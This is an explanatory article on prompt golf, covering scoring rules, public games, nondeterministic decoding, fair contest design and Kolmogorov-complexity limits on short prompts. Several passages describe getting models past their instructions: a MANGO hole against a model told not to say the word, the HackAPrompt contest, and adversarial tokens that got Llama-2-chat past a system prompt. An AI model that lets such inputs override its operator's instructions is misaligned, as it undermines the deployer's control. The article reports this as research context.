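# Prompt golf: the shortest prompt that produces a required output, and what it shows about prompt sensitivity and control

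## What prompt golf is and the terms it uses

Prompt golf is a game in which a player tries to get a required output from a language model with the shortest prompt the rules allow. A language model is a program that continues text, and the prompt is the text a person gives it to start from. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude treat the prompt as a message and reply to it. The target output is the text the player has to get back, which can be a word, a phrase or sometimes a number. Each puzzle is called a hole, and the lowest score wins.

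In one hole of a small web game, the prompt must produce exactly "42", and the player may not type a digit. Under the maker's rules in Product Hunt's *Prompt Golf*, a launch notice on a site for new software, each character adds 1 point to the score and each message adds another 10. A natural first try is to write a multiplication, "six times seven", which is 15 characters in one message and scores 25 points. Naming the number and asking for figures, as in "forty-two in digits", takes 19 characters and scores 29.

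The multiplication prompt scores four points lower, which is better, but it doesn't specify the form of the reply. A chat model may well answer "Six times seven is 42.", which is correct but fails the hole. The player could then send "digits only" as a second message. If the model replies with just 42, the player finishes the hole with 46 points, 25 for the first message and 21 for the second (11 characters plus 10 points). Sending both parts in one message, "six times seven, digits only", would have scored 38. A player who opened with "forty-two in digits" and got just 42 back would have scored 17 points fewer than the player who sent two messages.

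These attempts are hypothetical examples of the scoring, but there is evidence that models give wordy replies. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 chat models 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough. Of these, 126 were questions with a single factual answer, including simple arithmetic. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest reply that would still be correct and clear ("12", "Paris") and counted how many more characters the model used. Replies were often longer than this, and the typical excess varied about tenfold between models. So "six times seven" could win the hole on one model but not on another. Their measure is more forgiving than the game, since a reply of "42." would count as only one extra character, but a strict referee would reject it.

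### The problem stated formally

Let M be the model, y the target output and A the set of prompts the rules allow. The player is looking for

x* = the shortest x in A such that M(x) = y.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) poses almost the same problem for a different purpose. It tests whether a model has memorized a passage from its training data by finding the shortest prompt that makes the model output the passage word for word. This version has no set A and doesn't need one, because the test is whether the prompt can be shorter than the passage, and a prompt that quotes the whole passage never is. Prompt golf has to forbid quoting the target because a target like "42" is so short that quoting it is close to the shortest solution possible.

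A prompt solves the problem if it is minimal, meaning that it produces the target and no shorter allowed prompt does. There may be several minimal prompts or none. Showing that a prompt is minimal is much harder than finding one that works, because the player has to rule out every shorter prompt. For a 15-character prompt, there are about 10²⁰ strings of exactly fourteen lowercase letters and spaces alone. The top entry on a leaderboard is therefore the shortest prompt found so far, and the true minimum may be much shorter.

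Where the rules allow several messages, the player minimizes a cost instead of a plain length. For n messages x₁ to xₙ in the "42" game, that cost is

|x₁| + … + |xₙ| + 10n,

where |x| stands for the number of characters in x.

### What a rule-maker has to fix

Prompt length can be measured in characters or tokens. Characters are easy to count and explain, but a model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. By that average, "six times seven" is about four tokens, though it is three if each word is a single token. The unit affects how people play, because abbreviating a word saves characters but may not save tokens. A long common word can be one token, while a shortened or misspelt one breaks into several. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the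 component that splits text into tokens, which differs between models. Borisov and colleagues counted characters for that reason.

Some scores use other units. In Hugging Face's *GPT Golf*, the score is the number of turns, each limited to five words. The maker of a puzzle described in Ecosyste.ms' *GPTWorld* reports a score in tokens, counting both the player's input and the model's output.

The rules must also define what counts as a hit. GPT Golf ends as soon as the target word appears in the model's text. Under that rule, "Six times seven is 42." counts as a hit, and the 25-point prompt is probably good enough. In the formal statement, inclusion replaces the single target y with the set of all outputs that contain y, which is far easier to hit. Exact match allows nothing added or missing, though someone must still decide whether a closing full stop or a pair of quotation marks matters.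 Outputs commonly fail an exact match because the model adds a preamble. In one demonstration by Schwarzschild and colleagues, a chat model produced the famous quotation they wanted, but only after opening with "Sure! Here's a famous quote".

The list of banned words or characters defines A. Without it, a player could type "say 42" for 16 points, and the hole would test little more than copying. The ban on digits also rules out "6*7", which would score only 13, but "forty-two in digits" is still legal even though it states the answer in words. A program can check for forbidden characters instantly, but forbidden hints are harder to detect, so most rule-makers will settle for checking characters.

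The ban also allows "XLII", which scores 14 points, the lowest of any attempt so far. A model might reply with a bare 42, an explanation of Roman numerals, or something about the Super Bowl of 2008. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the prompt leaves out requirements and the model has to fill them in by default. In prompt golf, leaving out requirements improves the score as long as the model's defaults still produce the required output.

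If a game allows more than one turn, the rules must also say whether the target may appear in any reply or only in the last, and how many points an extra message adds. The model receives a second message together with the first message and the first reply, which is why "digits only" makes sense as a correction but would be useless as an opening. When each extra message adds 10 points, correcting a prompt afterwards usually gives a higher score, which is worse, than getting it right at the start. In the example the difference was 8 points, because the second message added 10 points but saved a comma and a space.

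### What the model reads besides the prompt

The model usually receives more than the player's 15 characters. Whoever runs the game can put instructions, called the system prompt, before the player's message, and players usually cannot see them. "Six times seven" would probably win if the system prompt required one-word answers, but it would fail if the system prompt required worked solutions. The maker of the web game promises a "vanilla" model, which suggests few or no such instructions.

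Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a system prompt on Llama-2-7B-chat, a chat model whose weights are public. The system prompt told the model to abstain from giving famous quotes, and the model refused a request for one. When they added a few odd-looking tokens, found by automated search, to the same request, the model produced the quotation. This was one quotation on one fairly old model, but it shows that a system prompt can change which prompts work without making the target output impossible to produce.

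*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) treats text that someone else has imposed, such as a system prompt, as the starting state of a system, and the player's text as the input that steers it. If s is the system prompt, the condition M(x) = y becomes M(s + x) = y, where s + x means s followed by x. A minimal prompt is then minimal only for that s, and a different system prompt may make the shortest prompt longer or shorter.

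A prompt's output also depends on whether the model is a base model or a chat model. Developers train a base model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Given "six times seven", it may continue with "is forty-two", the next line of a multiplication table, or the rest of a story about a schoolroom. Anthropic's glossary describes base models as not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers make a chat model by training a base model further on text laid out as a series of messages, so that it treats "six times seven" as something to answer.

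A chat model still works by continuing a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* stresses. Software uses a chat template to turn the conversation into one sequence. The template labels each message with a role (system, user or assistant) and inserts special tokens to mark where messages begin and end. Often it also adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn, without which some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Even models built on the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, can use different markers. The text added by the template goes into M but doesn't count towards a golfer's score. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched for short prompts on a chat model, they kept the template in place and searched only for tokens between the markers that open and close the instruction.

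### One reply or many

At every step, a language model computes a probability for each token it could write next, and a decoding procedure picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At a temperature of zero, sampling is equivalent to greedy decoding. The notation M(x) = y assumes greedy decoding, because a prompt has a single output only under that procedure. Schwarzschild and colleagues define M this way, and Bhargava and colleagues make the same assumption to keep randomness out of their analysis.

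With sampling, a prompt instead has a success rate, which is the share of repeated runs in which it produces the target. Suppose "XLII" produces only 42 in one run out of five. A player who runs it ten times has a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of at least one success. If the leaderboard keeps only the best run, that prompt will rank above a longer one that works every time. A careful rule-maker would set a minimum success rate and ask for the shortest prompt that meets it.

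In practice, greedy decoding can still give different outputs for the same prompt. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model from the Qwen3 family at temperature zero and got 80 different replies (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The replies varied because servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. This can change the sums slightly, and occasionally the difference is enough to change which token the model picks. When the researchers switched to routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

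All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A target like "42" takes only a few tokens, so it should be much less likely than a biography to vary between runs. That is an inference from one prompt on one model, however, and a heavily trimmed prompt may leave the model closer to a tie on its first token than a plain question does.

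Players on commercial systems may not have this choice. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can give different outputs even at temperature zero. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, which covers its newest models in late 2026, Anthropic tells developers to leave the temperature setting out of their requests. Those models also reject any request in which the developer has written the opening of the reply, which could otherwise help to suppress a preamble. On such models, the player has to do everything through the prompt, and success rate is the only fair measure of whether the prompt works.

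### Where the game comes from

Prompt golf takes its name and aim from code golf, a game in which programmers compete to solve a given problem with the shortest source code. A programming language has fixed rules for what code does, but a prompt golfer mostly has to test a wording to find out what output it produces.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) also described the underlying problem before chatbots became common, in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. Working with GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, they described the "inverse problem" of searching for a prompt that would produce a wanted continuation, and likened it to the art of persuasion. They wrote that a good prompt should be "not merely consistent with the desired continuation, but inconsistent with undesired continuations". "Six times seven" fails that test because it fits a bare 42 and a full sentence equally well.

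Their general advice was to build in redundancy, whereas prompt golf aims for the shortest prompt that works. But their own translation test partly contradicts that advice. On one version of GPT-3, a prompt that added only the names of the two languages and colons to the French phrase scored 33.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. A prompt with ten solved examples scored 27.9. On a smaller version, the short prompt scored lower, 23.5 against 25.1. Extra words can therefore help or hurt, and which they do can change with the model.

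The "42" hole raises three questions that also matter outside the game. Does a model exactly follow an instruction as terse as "digits only"? How much does wording matter when two prompts ask for the same thing but one is four characters shorter? Which outputs can a prompt of a given length produce from a given starting context?

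## Observed play: the games, their scoring rules and what their scores show

People have been playing versions of prompt golf in public since about 2022. The makers of these games have published the rules and, in two cases, a score of their own, but hardly anything about how other people play. The games are therefore better evidence about scoring rules than about how short a prompt can be.

### The games

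The oldest game is GPT Golf, whose file history on Hugging Face begins in about mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. The program draws a target word at random from a list. Each turn, the player adds up to five words to a running text, but can't type the target. The model continues the text, and the player wins when the target appears in a continuation. The model is GPT-2, a small base model that OpenAI released in 2019, so asking for the word is unlikely to help. The player has to write a text in which the target is a likely next word.

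The program's code, also on Hugging Face, shows some details that the posted rules leave out. The program searches for the target as a run of letters, so if the target were "art", a continuation containing "party" would win. It counts words by the spaces between them, so four words joined by hyphens count as one. It also limits the player's text and the continuation to 60 tokens combined. GPT-2 can write more than 50 tokens after a five-word opening, but only about 20 once the text has grown to thirty words, the most the program passes on. The first turn therefore leaves the most room for the target to appear by chance.

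GPTWorld (2023), by the computer scientist Sasha Rush, is a game subtitled "Prompt Golf". The player writes a prompt that gets GPT-4 to write code that solves a puzzle on a grid. In the project's GitHub description, Rush reports solving the big puzzle with roughly 2,000 tokens and offers to post better scores, but the leaderboard has no other entry. The 2,000 tokens include GPT-4's output, so the length of Rush's prompt can't be worked out from them.

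The web game Prompt Golf, which contains the "42" hole, seems to have launched in mid-2026, judging by its Product Hunt post number. In its four other holes, the player must get "hello world" without using either word, get "You are absolutely right" without using any of those words, describe *Titanic* using only emoji, and get the word MANGO from a model that apparently has instructions not to say it. Getting past an instruction is a different skill from phrasing a request briefly, but points from the last hole go into the same total.

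Requiring an exact match makes some of these holes harder than they look. Programming textbooks usually print the greeting as "Hello, World!", with a comma and an exclamation mark, and a chat model is likely to copy them. A model may also write "You're" where the target has "You are". The emoji hole doesn't specify whether the player or the model has to use the emoji. If it is the model, there is no single target output, and someone has to decide which descriptions count.

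The maker's launch notice does not name the model, and the only score it gives is the maker's own, 463. Five holes take at least five messages, which add 50 points, so the other 413 points came from characters and any extra messages. With one message per hole, that would average about 83 characters per message, more than five times the length of "six times seven". The notice doesn't break the score down by hole, but players who commented on the launch had trouble with the emoji and MANGO holes.

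Other games keep the banned words but score differently. In CreatiCode's *ChatGPT AI*, an undated tutorial in coding with blocks, learners build a game in which the player must get ChatGPT to reply "this is easy" without using any of the three words. Prompt length doesn't affect the score. Each attempt opens a new chat that doesn't include the failed ones. The reply must match the target exactly except for capitalization, so "This is easy." would lose because of the full stop. The tutorial's hint is to use the word "opposite". If the game checks for the letters "is" rather than the whole word, it also bans "list" and "Paris".

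Two recent games adapt Taboo, the party game in which a player describes a word without using the most obvious clues, by making a model the guesser. In the game launched in Product Hunt's *Language1*, the model must output only the target word, and the player can use neither that word nor five others. The leaderboards rank players on attempts, time and tokens. Its maker, kaandemirel, explains in *Language1* (2026), a post aimed at programmers, that a filter also blocks spelling the word out with gaps, translating it or putting it in code. Players can choose between several small models, and kaandemirel plans to build a benchmark from their games. ProgramAsWeights' *Alien Taboo* uses a single model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and long clues are not penalised.

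*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes HackAPrompt, a contest in which players tried to make a model produce an exact output despite its other instructions. Each token in the prompt lowered the score.

### How units and bans change the play

In the web game, "six times seven" beats "forty-two in digits" by four points. In GPT Golf, which counts turns, the two prompts tie because each fits into one turn. A player there has good reason to fill all five places with words that point towards the target, since saving words doesn't improve the score.

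Counting characters favours symbols and compact scripts. In Chinese, "six times seven" is 六乘七, which has three characters and no digits. It would score 13 points in the web game, one fewer than "XLII", but only if the game counts each Chinese character as one. The game runs on PHP, a programming language whose basic length function counts bytes. Each of these characters takes three bytes, so under that function the prompt would score 19 and lose to "XLII". Most single emoji take four bytes, which matters in the *Titanic* hole.

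Counting tokens removes most of the gain from abbreviation, but the score then depends on the choice of tokenizer. Language1 uses cl100k_base, which OpenAI made for its own models, and none of the models that kaandemirel lists uses exactly that tokenizer. Using one tokenizer for everyone lets players on different models compare scores, but each score only approximates the number of tokens the player's model processed.

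When a game also counts output tokens, a terse prompt can lose. "Six times seven" may save three or four input tokens but produce a worked explanation of fifty, so a player of GPTWorld may do better to add a few tokens asking for a short answer. The *clawbench tokengolf* contest from clanker.golf, for AI agents that write code, also counts the model's reasoning and the results of any tools it uses. Its score therefore measures the tokens used for the whole job, and the prompt is a small part of that total.

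| Game | What the score counts | What the player can't type | What pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Golf | Turns of up to five words | The target word | Filling every turn with strong associations |
| GPTWorld | Input and output tokens | No ban stated | Instructions that lead to short code |
| Prompt Golf | Characters, plus 10 per message | Digits or certain words, depending on the hole | Symbols, abbreviations and getting it right in one message |
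| CreatiCode challenge | Nothing beyond winning | The target's three words | Any wording that works, at any length |
| Language1 | Attempts, time and tokens | The target and five other words | Fast, indirect clues in common words |
| Alien Taboo | Nothing for length | The secret word | Full descriptions |

Bans affect play as much as units do. If only the target word is banned, a player can use the most closely related words, such as "fruit" and "red" for "apple". Language1 bans those two words in kaandemirel's example, so the player needs a less direct clue, which will often be longer. A difference in scores between two games may therefore reflect their bans rather than the players or the models.

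### How much of a score is luck

A leaderboard that keeps each player's best run rewards retries. Suppose again that "XLII" works 20% of the time and "forty-two in digits" works 95% of the time. Anyone who needed the answer would choose the longer prompt, but "XLII" beats it by 15 points on the leaderboard.

If players had to pay for their failures, the order would reverse. A player who repeats a prompt in fresh chats until it works, and pays for every attempt, spends on average

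c / p

points, where c is the cost of one attempt and p is the success rate. That comes to 14 / 0.2 = 70 points for "XLII" and 29 / 0.95, or about 31, for "forty-two in digits". To draw level, "XLII" would need a success rate of about 46%.

The web game counts every message within a run towards the score, but a player can replay the course without penalty. How much this helps depends on whether the leaderboard uses the best complete run or the best score at each hole. A player who relies on prompts that work 20% of the time needs an average of 3,125 complete runs before the prompts at all five holes work first time. If the game kept the best score at each hole, about 25 tries across the five holes would be enough.

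The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for at least one hit in n tries assumes that every try has the same chance and that one result doesn't affect the next. This is reasonable when one prompt is repeated in fresh chats, but less so when a player tries different prompts for the same target, because some targets are hard whatever the player writes. ProgramAsWeights tested a Chinese version of its guesser on 20 words, with two descriptions of each. The model guessed correctly from 67.5% of the descriptions, and it guessed 80% of the words from at least one description. These percentages imply that it guessed 11 words from both descriptions, 5 from only one and 4 from neither. If the tries had been independent, it would have guessed about 89% of the words at least once. The difference is only about two words, so it is weak evidence that a second wording helps less than the formula predicts.

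Repeated runs can show whether a prompt is reliable, but it takes more of them than players might expect. Suppose a prompt works 20 times out of 20. The highest failure rate f that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − f)²⁰ = 0.05,

which gives f ≈ 0.14. In other words, a prompt that fails one time in seven still has about a 5% chance of a perfect record over 20 runs. To bring the limit below 5%, a tester needs 59 successes in a row, and to bring it below 1%, 299.

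Even this is too generous to the top entry on a leaderboard, because that entry was selected from many. A prompt that works 80% of the time has only a 1.2% chance of succeeding in all 20 of 20 runs. But if 100 players each enter a different prompt of that quality, there is a 69% chance that at least one prompt succeeds every time. A reader of the leaderboard would see only that prompt and its 20 successes, not the other 99 prompts.

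### Changes behind the scenes

Even at temperature zero, replies can vary with the load on the server. In the Feynman experiment, the most common reply appeared only 78 times in 1,000 runs. Thinking Machines points out that the server would give the same replies if it received the same full set of requests from all users, but a player controls only one of those requests. If a player's prompt leaves the model close to a tie between "42" and "Six", the result could depend on how busy the server is.

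An organiser can prevent this by using routines that give the same result for any batch size, but replies take longer. In a test by Thinking Machines on a smaller model, the time to produce 1,000 replies rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version built into SGLang, a program for running models on servers. A small game could easily tolerate the slowdown, but it would need a model with public weights, because players and organisers can't change how a commercial provider runs its servers.

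Whoever runs a game can also replace the model or edit the system prompt overnight, and players will notice only that old prompts have stopped working or that new records have become easy. One stored version of GPT Golf's code on Hugging Face has the call to GPT-2 switched off and returns "more words" to everything the player types. It looks like a developer's placeholder, but the rules and the screen are the same as in the working version. A player who used it could not have won with most targets and would not have been told why.

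Naming the model helps others check a result if the name is specific enough. Anyone can still download GPT-2 and check an old GPT Golf prompt. Language1's default is "Gemma 3 Instruct", which covers several models of very different sizes. In the web game, a player who beats the maker's 463 today can't tell whether the maker used the same model.

### Who plays and how hard they search

People chose to play these games and chose whether to post their scores. The maker of the web game asked people to post their final score and cleverest prompt. Such posts are a poor guide to what a typical player can do, though they are useful for finding clever prompts. The games also seem to have few players. The maker told one player that the leaderboard needed "more action", and kaandemirel warned that Language1's public lobbies might be empty. A record set among few players may be beaten as soon as more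 people join, even if the new players are no better at the game. If each new player has a 1% chance of finding a shorter prompt, the chance that at least one of 100 new players finds one is 63%.

A record also doesn't show how much searching went into it. One player may find a 15-character prompt on the third try, another may find it on the three-hundredth, and a third may copy it. The web game lets players read each other's transcripts, which discourages cheating but also lets a later player start from the best prompt so far and trim it. Language1 counts attempts, which should discourage blind searching. But people can play without an account, so a player could practise as a guest, then sign in and enter the finished prompt as a first attempt.

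There appears to be no controlled study of prompt golf. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) covers a similar subject, but it automatically shortens prompts that already work and involves no players. *ArtWhisperer*, the nearest research on recorded play, used a game in which players wrote prompts for an image generator to try to match a target image, and received a similarity score after each attempt. It collected 51,026 interactions from 2,250 players, about 23 per player, across 191 images. The dataset includes the failed attempts that a leaderboard leaves out, so it can show how people search for a prompt. But players were scored on similarity, so they had no reason to keep their prompts short.

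### A fairer score

An organiser could repair most of these faults without changing the game much. The following rules would be enough for a contest between prompts.

1. The organiser publishes the exact model version, the system prompt, the chat template and the decoding settings, and keeps them fixed until the contest ends.
2. A public program measures length and decides what counts as a hit, so players can check in advance how it treats capitals, full stops and Chinese characters.
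3. Every player gets the same number of practice attempts at each hole, and the organiser logs them all.
4. Every player then enters one prompt per hole.
5. After entries close, the organiser runs each prompt 124 times in fresh chats, spread over several days, and accepts it if it misses no more than twice.
6. The shortest accepted prompt wins, and the organiser publishes its number of hits and the number of practice attempts next to its length.

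A shorter test requiring 59 hits in 59 runs would also reject at least 95% of prompts whose true success rate is 95% or lower, but it would reject many good prompts too. A prompt that works 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing it. Allowing two misses in 124 runs raises that chance to 87% and gives the same protection against unreliable prompts. The extra runs cost very little when the prompt is a few tokens long and the target is one word.

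A 5% chance of accepting a poor prompt is still too high for a contest with hundreds of entries, because the winner comes from among the shortest prompts, which are often the least reliable. The organiser should put the provisional winner through a second set of 124 runs. A prompt with a 95% success rate would pass both sets about once in 400 attempts. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a similar check in a contest for training models, where the organisers independently reproduced every entry on the leaderboard for records.

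With an open model, the organiser can let anyone repeat the test. The software that LMSYS describes accepts a seed with each request, a number that fixes the random draws so that a prompt gets the same reply every time, even at a higher temperature. The organiser would pick the 124 seeds after entries close and then publish them. Players who knew the seeds beforehand could search for prompts that worked only with those seeds. On a commercial model without this control, the organiser can at least spread the runs over several days, so that each prompt is tested both when servers are quiet and when they are busy.

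The practice log has to come from the organiser's own server, since players could easily leave out their failures. Similarly, clanker.golf accepts self-reported token counts for practice, but its main leaderboard requires logs with a signature or a usage record from the model's provider. Private practice on a copy of the same open model won't appear in any log. Publishing everything about the model makes such practice easier, and the only full remedy is supervised play.

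The holes need testing too. ProgramAsWeights found that some familiar words made hopeless targets. People could hardly describe "sundial", for example, without "sun", "shadow" or "time", and all of these led to wrong guesses. The developers generated about 4,000 candidate words and had a larger model play the human. They kept a word only if the guesser found it within eight rounds in at least four of five trials, then removed uncommon and unsuitable words, which left 361. Five trials make a coarse filter, since a word the guesser finds only half the time still has a 19% chance of passing. But the method takes little effort, and a prompt-golf organiser could use it to drop holes that nobody can solve.

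These rules let an organiser compare prompts. To compare players, or to test whether advice such as "cut every polite word" lowers scores, the organiser would have to recruit people instead of taking whoever turns up, choose at random who gets the advice, and keep everyone's prompts hidden until the last player had finished.

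## Theory: how short a prompt can be

Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces only one output, so no model can have a short prompt for every long output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token prompts (50,000²) but about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs (50,000¹⁰). At most about one in 4 × 10³⁷ of those outputs can be produced by a two-token prompt.

Adding tokens to the prompt helps less than one might expect. If V is the size of the vocabulary, prompts of up to k tokens can produce at most a fraction of roughly

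Vᵏ / Vⁿ

of all n-token strings. For nine-token prompts and ten-token strings, that is still only one in 50,000.

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, makes the same count for computer programs that print strings of bits. More than three-quarters of the strings of any length have no program that is more than two bits shorter than the string. The count overstates how many strings short programs can print, because it assumes that each program prints a different string of the right length, when some print the same string and some never finish. Prompts overlap too, since "six times seven" and "XLII" may both produce 42.

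### What counting leaves open

Changing the rules of the game barely affects the count. With sampling, a prompt can produce many outputs, but their probabilities add up to 1, so at most five can each have a success rate of 20% or higher. If the target only has to appear somewhere in the reply, a reply of 1,009 tokens contains 1,000 ten-token strings, so the two-token prompts cover at most 2.5 trillion of the 10⁴⁷ possible strings. A system prompt can change which strings have short prompts, but not the limit on how many do. Bédard notes that the count for programs also holds when the computer receives extra information alongside the program.

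Nearly all of those 10⁴⁷ strings, however, are nonsense that nobody would choose as a target. If sensible text offered 20 plausible tokens at every step, there would be about 10¹³ sensible ten-token texts. That is 4,000 times the number of two-token prompts but only a twelfth of the number of three-token prompts, so there are enough three-token prompts for each of those texts to have its own.

That would take a model that assigned its short prompts to outputs very efficiently. Bédard illustrates efficient assignment with a race between eight horses. Naming the winner takes three bits if every horse has a code of the same length. But if the favourite wins half the races and four outsiders win one in 64 each, a one-bit code for the favourite and six-bit codes for the outsiders help bring the average down to two bits. Nobody trains a chat model to assign its short prompts this way. A chat model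 probably gives much the same reply to "hi", "hello" and "hey", which uses three very short prompts for one output.

A one-character prompt for "42" would score 11 points, and counting does not rule one out. A standard English keyboard has 85 characters other than digits, including the space, and there are only 90 two-digit numbers. Whether such a prompt exists depends on the model.

### Quote, compute or recall

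Copying sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt. If a model copies reliably, a player can always send a short instruction followed by the target. "Repeat exactly:" takes perhaps three tokens, so a ten-token target never needs a prompt of more than about 13. All but one in 50,000 ten-token strings need at least ten, so the shortest prompt for almost any such string has between ten and about 13 tokens, which leaves little room to shorten the copying prompt.

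In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the equivalent for computers, the program "print x; halt". They add that the program must also mark where x ends, which takes a few more bits. A chat template already marks the end of the player's message, so a target that comes last needs no marker. Copying can still fail if the target looks like an instruction. A model asked to repeat "Ignore this and say hello" may just say hello. Quotation marks around the target might prevent this, but they would add to the score.

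A prompt much shorter than its target must leave out some of the text, so the model has to supply the rest. The model can compute the missing text by applying a rule to what the prompt contains, as in "ha, fifty times", or recall it from training, as when "Gettysburg Address" produces some 270 words. Some requests can use either method. A model has probably memorized the first few dozen digits of pi, but it would have to calculate later ones.

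All three methods can in principle produce "42". "Say 42" quotes the target. "Six times seven" specifies a computation, though a model may recall the answer from the multiplication table. "Meaning of life" relies on recall, because a computer gives 42 as the answer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. It has 15 characters and would tie with the multiplication at 25 points, but a chat model might discuss philosophy instead. A programmer might try "ord('*')", which in Python returns 42, the character code of an asterisk. That prompt would score 18.

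If a prompt can't use the target's words, it can't quote the target, so there is no longer a guarantee that the shortest prompt is at most a few tokens longer than the target. This hardly matters when the target is famous or follows a pattern. For a random 20-digit number, however, a ban on digits can mean spelling them out as words, which takes about 99 characters on average, compared with 20 for the number itself.

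The player can recover much of the loss with a code. "Letters to digits, a is zero:" takes 30 characters with the space after it, and each digit then adds one letter, so a 20-digit number takes 50 characters. The code is shorter than spelling out the digits for any random number of eight digits or more. The model has to compute the number, but the prompt still contains every digit in encoded form, so a rule-maker who wants to prevent copying has to ban codes as well, as Language1 does.

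### Kolmogorov complexity

Mathematicians have studied a very similar problem since the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea independently. For a machine T that runs programs, the complexity of a string y is

K(y) = the length of the shortest p such that T(p) = y.

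Replacing the program p with a prompt and the machine T with a language model gives the golfer's problem, except that no words are banned. Conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints y when the machine also receives another text s. This corresponds to golf with a system prompt s, where the condition is M(s + x) = y.

Strings with a simple pattern have low complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of 10,000 ones in a row, which a one-line loop can print. Most strings have no such pattern, and their complexity is about equal to their length. The first case corresponds to computing the output, and the second to quoting it. Recall would correspond to a machine with a built-in library of texts.

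Kolmogorov complexity can largely ignore what a machine has built in, thanks to a result called the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the complexities K₁ and K₂ satisfy

|K₁(y) − K₂(y)| ≤ C

for every string y, where C doesn't depend on y. The proof is short. Someone writes a translator from one language to the other, and placing it in front of any program makes that program run in the other language. C is the length of the longer of the two translators needed, one for each direction.

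For long strings, a fixed difference hardly matters. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's view that reasonable choices of machine should give values that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which is small enough that the complexity of *War and Peace* practically doesn't depend on the machine. The same difference would be large in prompt golf. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 16 bits, so 300 bits is about 19 tokens, far more than any of the prompts for "42". The difference may also be much larger than Kolmogorov expected, since *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out that the theorem sets no practical limit on it.

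Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that the theory of Kolmogorov complexity is about how complexity grows as strings get longer, and that a statement about the complexity of one particular string is not very meaningful. A prompt-golf record is such a statement, so it holds only for the model it was set on.

Language models lack even the theorem's guarantee, because nobody has a translator prompt that makes one chat model behave exactly like another. A general-purpose computer also runs every valid program as written, but a chat model given a perfect description of the target may still misread it, refuse, miscalculate or add a preamble.

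### Whether anyone can find the minimum

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Bédard proves this with a version of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". The phrase describes that number in 19 syllables.

No program can calculate the complexity of every string. If one could, a second program could use it to check one string after another until it found a string with a complexity above some large number B, and then print that string. The second program would contain only the first program, the number B and a few instructions, which together take fewer than B bits if B is large enough. It would therefore describe the string in fewer than B bits, which contradicts the string's complexity being above B.

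Prompt golf avoids this problem if the game limits the length of replies, because every prompt then gives its output within a known number of steps. Under greedy decoding, an organiser could test all the one-token prompts, then all the two-token prompts, and so on, and the first prompt to succeed would certainly be as short as possible. But at 1,000 prompts a second, testing the two-token prompts would take 29 days and the three-token prompts about 4,000 years.

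In practice, a golfer who has found the shortest prompt can't tell that it is the shortest, and someone estimating Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem with the shortest program. Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover summarized this as "You know, but you do not know you know", which Grünwald and Vitányi quote.

### A model that can run any program

Although chat models don't reliably run every description, a transformer, the type of neural network behind most of them, can in principle do so. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single fixed transformer can compute anything a computer can if it receives the right prompt. For every computable function f there is a prompt π such that, for every input x,

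readout(Γ(π + x)) = f(x).

Here Γ is the transformer, x is the tokenized input, and Readout is a simple procedure that extracts the answer from the transformer's output.

Qiu and colleagues prove the result by constructing the transformer. They use a tiny programming language for a machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions move along a tape, write a digit, stop, or jump to another instruction depending on the current digit. The prompt is a program in this language, and the whole system needs only 23 different tokens. The transformer runs the program by writing down each step. It has no tape, so at every step it uses the prompt and the steps it has already written to work out which instruction comes next and what the tapes would now contain. When the program stops, the transformer writes the answer between two marker tokens.

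The transformer has to compute its answers, not recall them or copy them from the prompt. A transformer of fixed size can't have memorized every computable function, because there are infinitely many. A finite prompt can't list all the answers either, because a function may have infinitely many inputs. The computation is fairly efficient, needing at most on the order of t log t tokens of working for a calculation that takes t steps on a standard theoretical computer.

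These results don't show that a trained model has such prompts. Qiu and colleagues chose the transformer's weights by hand and assumed exact arithmetic, a simplified form of attention and as much working space as the calculation needs. They proved that the transformer design doesn't prevent universal prompting, but training on ordinary text may not produce a model that can do it.

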